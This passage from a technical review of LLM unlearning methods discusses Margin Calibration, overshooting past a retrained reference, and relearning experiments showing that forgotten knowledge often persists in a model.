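3. **There is a floor.** Where the two forces balance, the average log-odds of the correct token, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, stay above some finite level.
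4. **The margin is at least as high as the log-odds.** The strongest wrong token can't have a probability above $1-p$. If the right token has 2 per cent and the strongest wrong one 10 per cent, the log-odds are −3.9 and the margin is −1.6.

If the floor lies above the reference's margin, the model must stop short of the reference.

The fourth step always holds. The first follows from the loss only for NPO and its variants, SimNPO and JensUn. Gradient difference keeps pushing at nearly full strength, and UNDIAL's push disappears when the token reaches its training target, which is above zero. For these two, and for RMU and PDU, Yin and colleagues assume the floor. Even for the NPO family, the fading push only makes a floor plausible, and the proof does not calculate where it lies.

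They tested the conclusion by measuring the log-odds directly. In 34 of the 42 models, the log-odds exceeded the reference's margin, which guarantees a positive gap without any assumption. But the measured margins had already shown a positive gap in those models, so this adds little. Neither measurement shows that the retain term stopped them.

Any floor also depends on the settings. In the earlier example, where a forget and a retain example share one logit, a fading ascent force and a KL penalty balance at a probability of 0.68 if the forget weight is 1, 0.1 if it is about 9, and 0.01 if it is about 90. There may be no floor at all if the model can lower the forget probabilities without affecting the retain set, as a network with billions of parameters probably can to some extent. The fading weight would then only slow the forgetting.

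Yin and colleagues argue that longer training would not help, because it does not change the stationary points. But if the models are still drifting at a logarithmic rate, their margins should continue to fall, though very slowly. Running the same methods for many more epochs would show which explanation is right.

### A push that lasts until the target

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose, Margin Calibration, adds a second forget loss, which is a smooth hinge on the margin of every answer token:

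$$\frac1\kappa\log\!\big(1+e^{\kappa(m-m_{\text{ref}})}\big),\qquad\kappa=5.$$

Here $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's margin for the same token. The push on the correct token's logit is 0.99 when the margin is 1 above the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.007 when it is 1 below. The push therefore depends on where the margin is relative to the target, regardless of how improbable the token has become. A hard cap works similarly, but here each token has its own stopping level.

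The method briefly continues training a model that has already gone through unlearning. It uses the original method's loss together with the hinge, and a KL penalty on unrelated instructions limits the damage to other abilities.

To measure incomplete forgetting, Yin and colleagues briefly retrain the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and then test it on the rest. If the model can answer those questions again, it had probably kept the information in some form. They score the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with the correct answer.

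Margin Calibration lowered ROUGE-L after retraining for all fourteen methods at one billion parameters, and the mean fell from 0.41 to 0.18. Mean model utility also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11 when both were measured with the same evaluation program. The starting utility was 0.44 under a different program. Across all sizes, benchmarks and forget sets, Margin Calibration reduced recovery in all 97 comparisons but improved utility in only 6 of 84.

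The loss of broader knowledge was often smaller. At eight billion parameters, eleven of the fourteen models stayed within about 0.03 of their previous MMLU score, but JensUn's fell from 0.67 to 0.24, about the level of guessing.

### Overshooting as a failure of its own

Most of the models went far past the reference, although the name "calibration" suggests they would end near it. The table shows selected methods at one billion parameters. RSNPO and CRNPO are variants of NPO. A forget quality above 0.05 passes TOFU's test.

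| Starting method | Recovery before | Recovery after | Utility after | Cliff gap after | Forget quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −91 | <0.0001 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −82 | 0.002 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −43 | <0.0001 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −4.0 | <0.0001 |
| RSNPO | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| CRNPO | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.04 | −0.9 | 0.79 |
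| UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.21 | +1.8 | 0.009 |

The average gap over all fourteen methods was −30.8, probably in part because the hinge is one-sided. It stops pushing a margin down once the margin is below its target, but it never pulls the margin back up, and the original forget loss may still be pushing it down. Tokens also share parameters, so lowering the margin of a token above its target can also lower the margins of tokens already below theirs.

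RSNPO and CRNPO ended closest to the reference's margin and were the only two of the fourteen to pass the forget-quality test. Their utility is too low for either model to be usable, but the pattern suggests that going past the reference's margin is no better than stopping short of it if the aim is to resemble the reference.

Overshooting can also reveal what the developer removed. A detector that uses a model's loss to guess whether an example was in the training data scores 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Its mean score fell from 0.85 to 0.17 under Margin Calibration. A score of 0.17 is as informative as 0.83, since an observer can reverse the detector's answers. The distance from chance, averaged over five detectors, barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32. On the MUSE news articles, where most methods were already close to the reference, Margin Calibration raised this distance from 0.03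 to 0.23, creating a signal where there had hardly been one.

Overshooting also harms forecasting models. *TS-Unlearn*, an unlearning method for these models, drives predictions on the forget set towards random noise. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) compares that target with a model retrained without a year of financial crisis. The retrained model still predicts the deleted year better than noise, because it has learned patterns from other years that also hold in that one. As unlearning pushed the original model's skill on the deleted year towards zero, its skill on the test year fell from 0.49 to 0.42, whereas retraining would have raised it.

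### Choosing between a target and a fading weight

If a weight depends only on probability, a rare name and a common word with the same probability get the same weight. The next table shows how strongly three methods push down the logit of a token to which the reference assigns a probability of 0.6 or 0.001. It assumes two possible tokens, so the margin equals the logit. Matching minimises half the squared difference between the model's margin and the reference's. A negative number means that the method pushes the logit up.

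| Reference's probability | Current probability | Ascent weighted by $p$ | Hinge, $\kappa=5$ | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −5.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.3 |

When both tokens have a current probability of 0.5, the fading weight pushes them down equally hard, although one is already below its target and the other is still far above its own. This is the missing-targets problem for single tokens, and *BalDRO* (2026) describes the same problem for whole examples. The hinge stops pushing once a token reaches its target, and matching also raises the probability of a token that has fallen below it.

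The pull in matching grows in proportion to the distance, as a point's pull on the mean does. That is dangerous when a point can lie anywhere, but matching measures the distance from a finite target, where the model should end up.

Georgiev and colleagues tested matching on image classifiers, using the true outputs of retrained models as targets. Matching came close to the retrained models with less than 5 per cent of the computation of full retraining. Training from scratch needed more than 60 per cent of that computation to do as well on the forget set. Matching needed targets for only a sample of the retain set, equal to about 4 per cent of the training data.

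The targets are hard to obtain without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues found that a simple prediction, based only on how much each example affects the model's output on that same example, worked for random forget sets. It did worse when the forget examples were related, because removing one also changes the right target for the others.

Margin Calibration has the same difficulty, since its main version takes its targets from a retrained reference. Yin and colleagues also tried a version that uses the original model's margins instead, but these don't give the model a meaningful place to stop. Earlier unlearning has already pushed the margins below that level, so the forget hinge is mostly inactive. Most of the effect comes from the original forget loss, while a second hinge protects the retain set. Mean recovery was 0.20, nearly as low as with the reference, but utility was only 0.07.

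Stopping at a target average margin didn't reliably help either. An average can't show which tokens have gone too far. Yin and colleagues ended some runs when the average margin reached −2, −5 or −10. Utility was between 0.18 and 0.24 for the runs starting from NPO, compared with 0.21 for the standard run. When they started from gradient difference, utility was zero at all three targets, so the damage had occurred before the average reached −2.

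Information from the reference was more useful for choosing which tokens to push. In another test, the researchers multiplied the hinge by $1-p_{\text{ref}}$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's probability for the correct token. This factor spares ordinary words, which the reference also predicts well, and acts as an importance weight that needs no hand labelling. When they started from NPO, utility rose from 0.21 to 0.29, while recovery rose only from 0.25 to 0.28. But utility fell when they started from gradient difference or SimNPO. In those cases the original forget loss was still active, and for SimNPO, switching it off removed most of the damage.

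### Hidden or removed?

Much of the concern about fading weights is that they hide knowledge without removing it. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of forgetting: the model's behaviour no longer shows the knowledge, its internal representation of the knowledge is weaker, or it is equivalent to a retrained model. A low probability for the forgotten answer establishes only the first level.

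Several experiments suggest that unlearning often stops at that level. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) split a model's internal representations into components and found that unlearning mostly changed the few largest and hardly affected the rest. Later retraining restored the largest components first. According to *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), forgotten knowledge can return even when the new training data are unrelated to it. A model can't relearn facts from data that don't contain them, so this is strong evidence that some of the knowledge remained in the model after unlearning.

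In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that unlearning adds an *inhibitor*, a single circuit that suppresses the whole forget set, so retraining on one part of the set also disables the inhibitor for the rest. In a small classification task, they unlearned two groups of points, A and B, which brought accuracy on A down to 2 per cent. Retraining on B alone raised accuracy on A to 93 per cent.

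Incomplete forgetting also occurs with methods that don't use fading weights. The toy task used ordinary training on changed labels, with no gradient ascent. Gu and colleagues found masked knowledge in models trained to answer "I don't know", which often refused open questions about the forgotten material but still did well on multiple-choice questions about it. In the 2025 fine-tuning experiments, models trained with RMU, which scrambles internal features, forgot more than those trained with its rival, but then recovered faster.

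A push that never fades also fails to prevent recovery. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues at one billion parameters, recovery was higher for gradient difference (0.43) than for NPO (0.35). Across the fourteen original models, the published figures do give a rank correlation of about 0.6, with models that stopped at a higher margin tending to recover more, but the many NPO variants account for part of that pattern. Constraints on the retain loss don't solve the problem either. *BLADE* (2026) reports that retraining reversed some of the forgetting achieved by both its own constrained method and PDU, although a language-model judge had rated BLADE's forgetting as nearly perfect.

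Recovery scores also need a baseline, because retraining teaches the model new things as well as restoring what it knew. On TOFU, even a model that has never seen an author can learn the usual form of the answers. If it writes the right sentence with an invented name, its answer shares most of its words with the correct one and gets a fairly high ROUGE-L. A very low score may mean that the model has trouble writing fluent answers, rather than that it has forgotten more. One of the calibrated models answered a question about an author's name with a string of repeated punctuation marks.

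An unlearned model should be compared with a model retrained without the forget data and put through the same test. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison on TOFU with Llama-2. Models unlearned by plain ascent, by NPO and by training on "I don't know" all recovered the forgotten knowledge quickly. The model unlearned with the paper's own method resisted better but still recovered more than the retrained model. So some knowledge remains after unlearning, including after plain ascent.

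Changing the order of unlearning can reduce recovery without changing the loss. Qian and colleagues first unlearn group A while training the model to keep B, then unlearn both. In the toy task, retraining on B then raised accuracy on A to just 30 per cent, though retraining on A still restored B almost completely. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, the same procedure made RMU more resistant to recovery. It also helped SimNPO, though less, without changing its fading weight.
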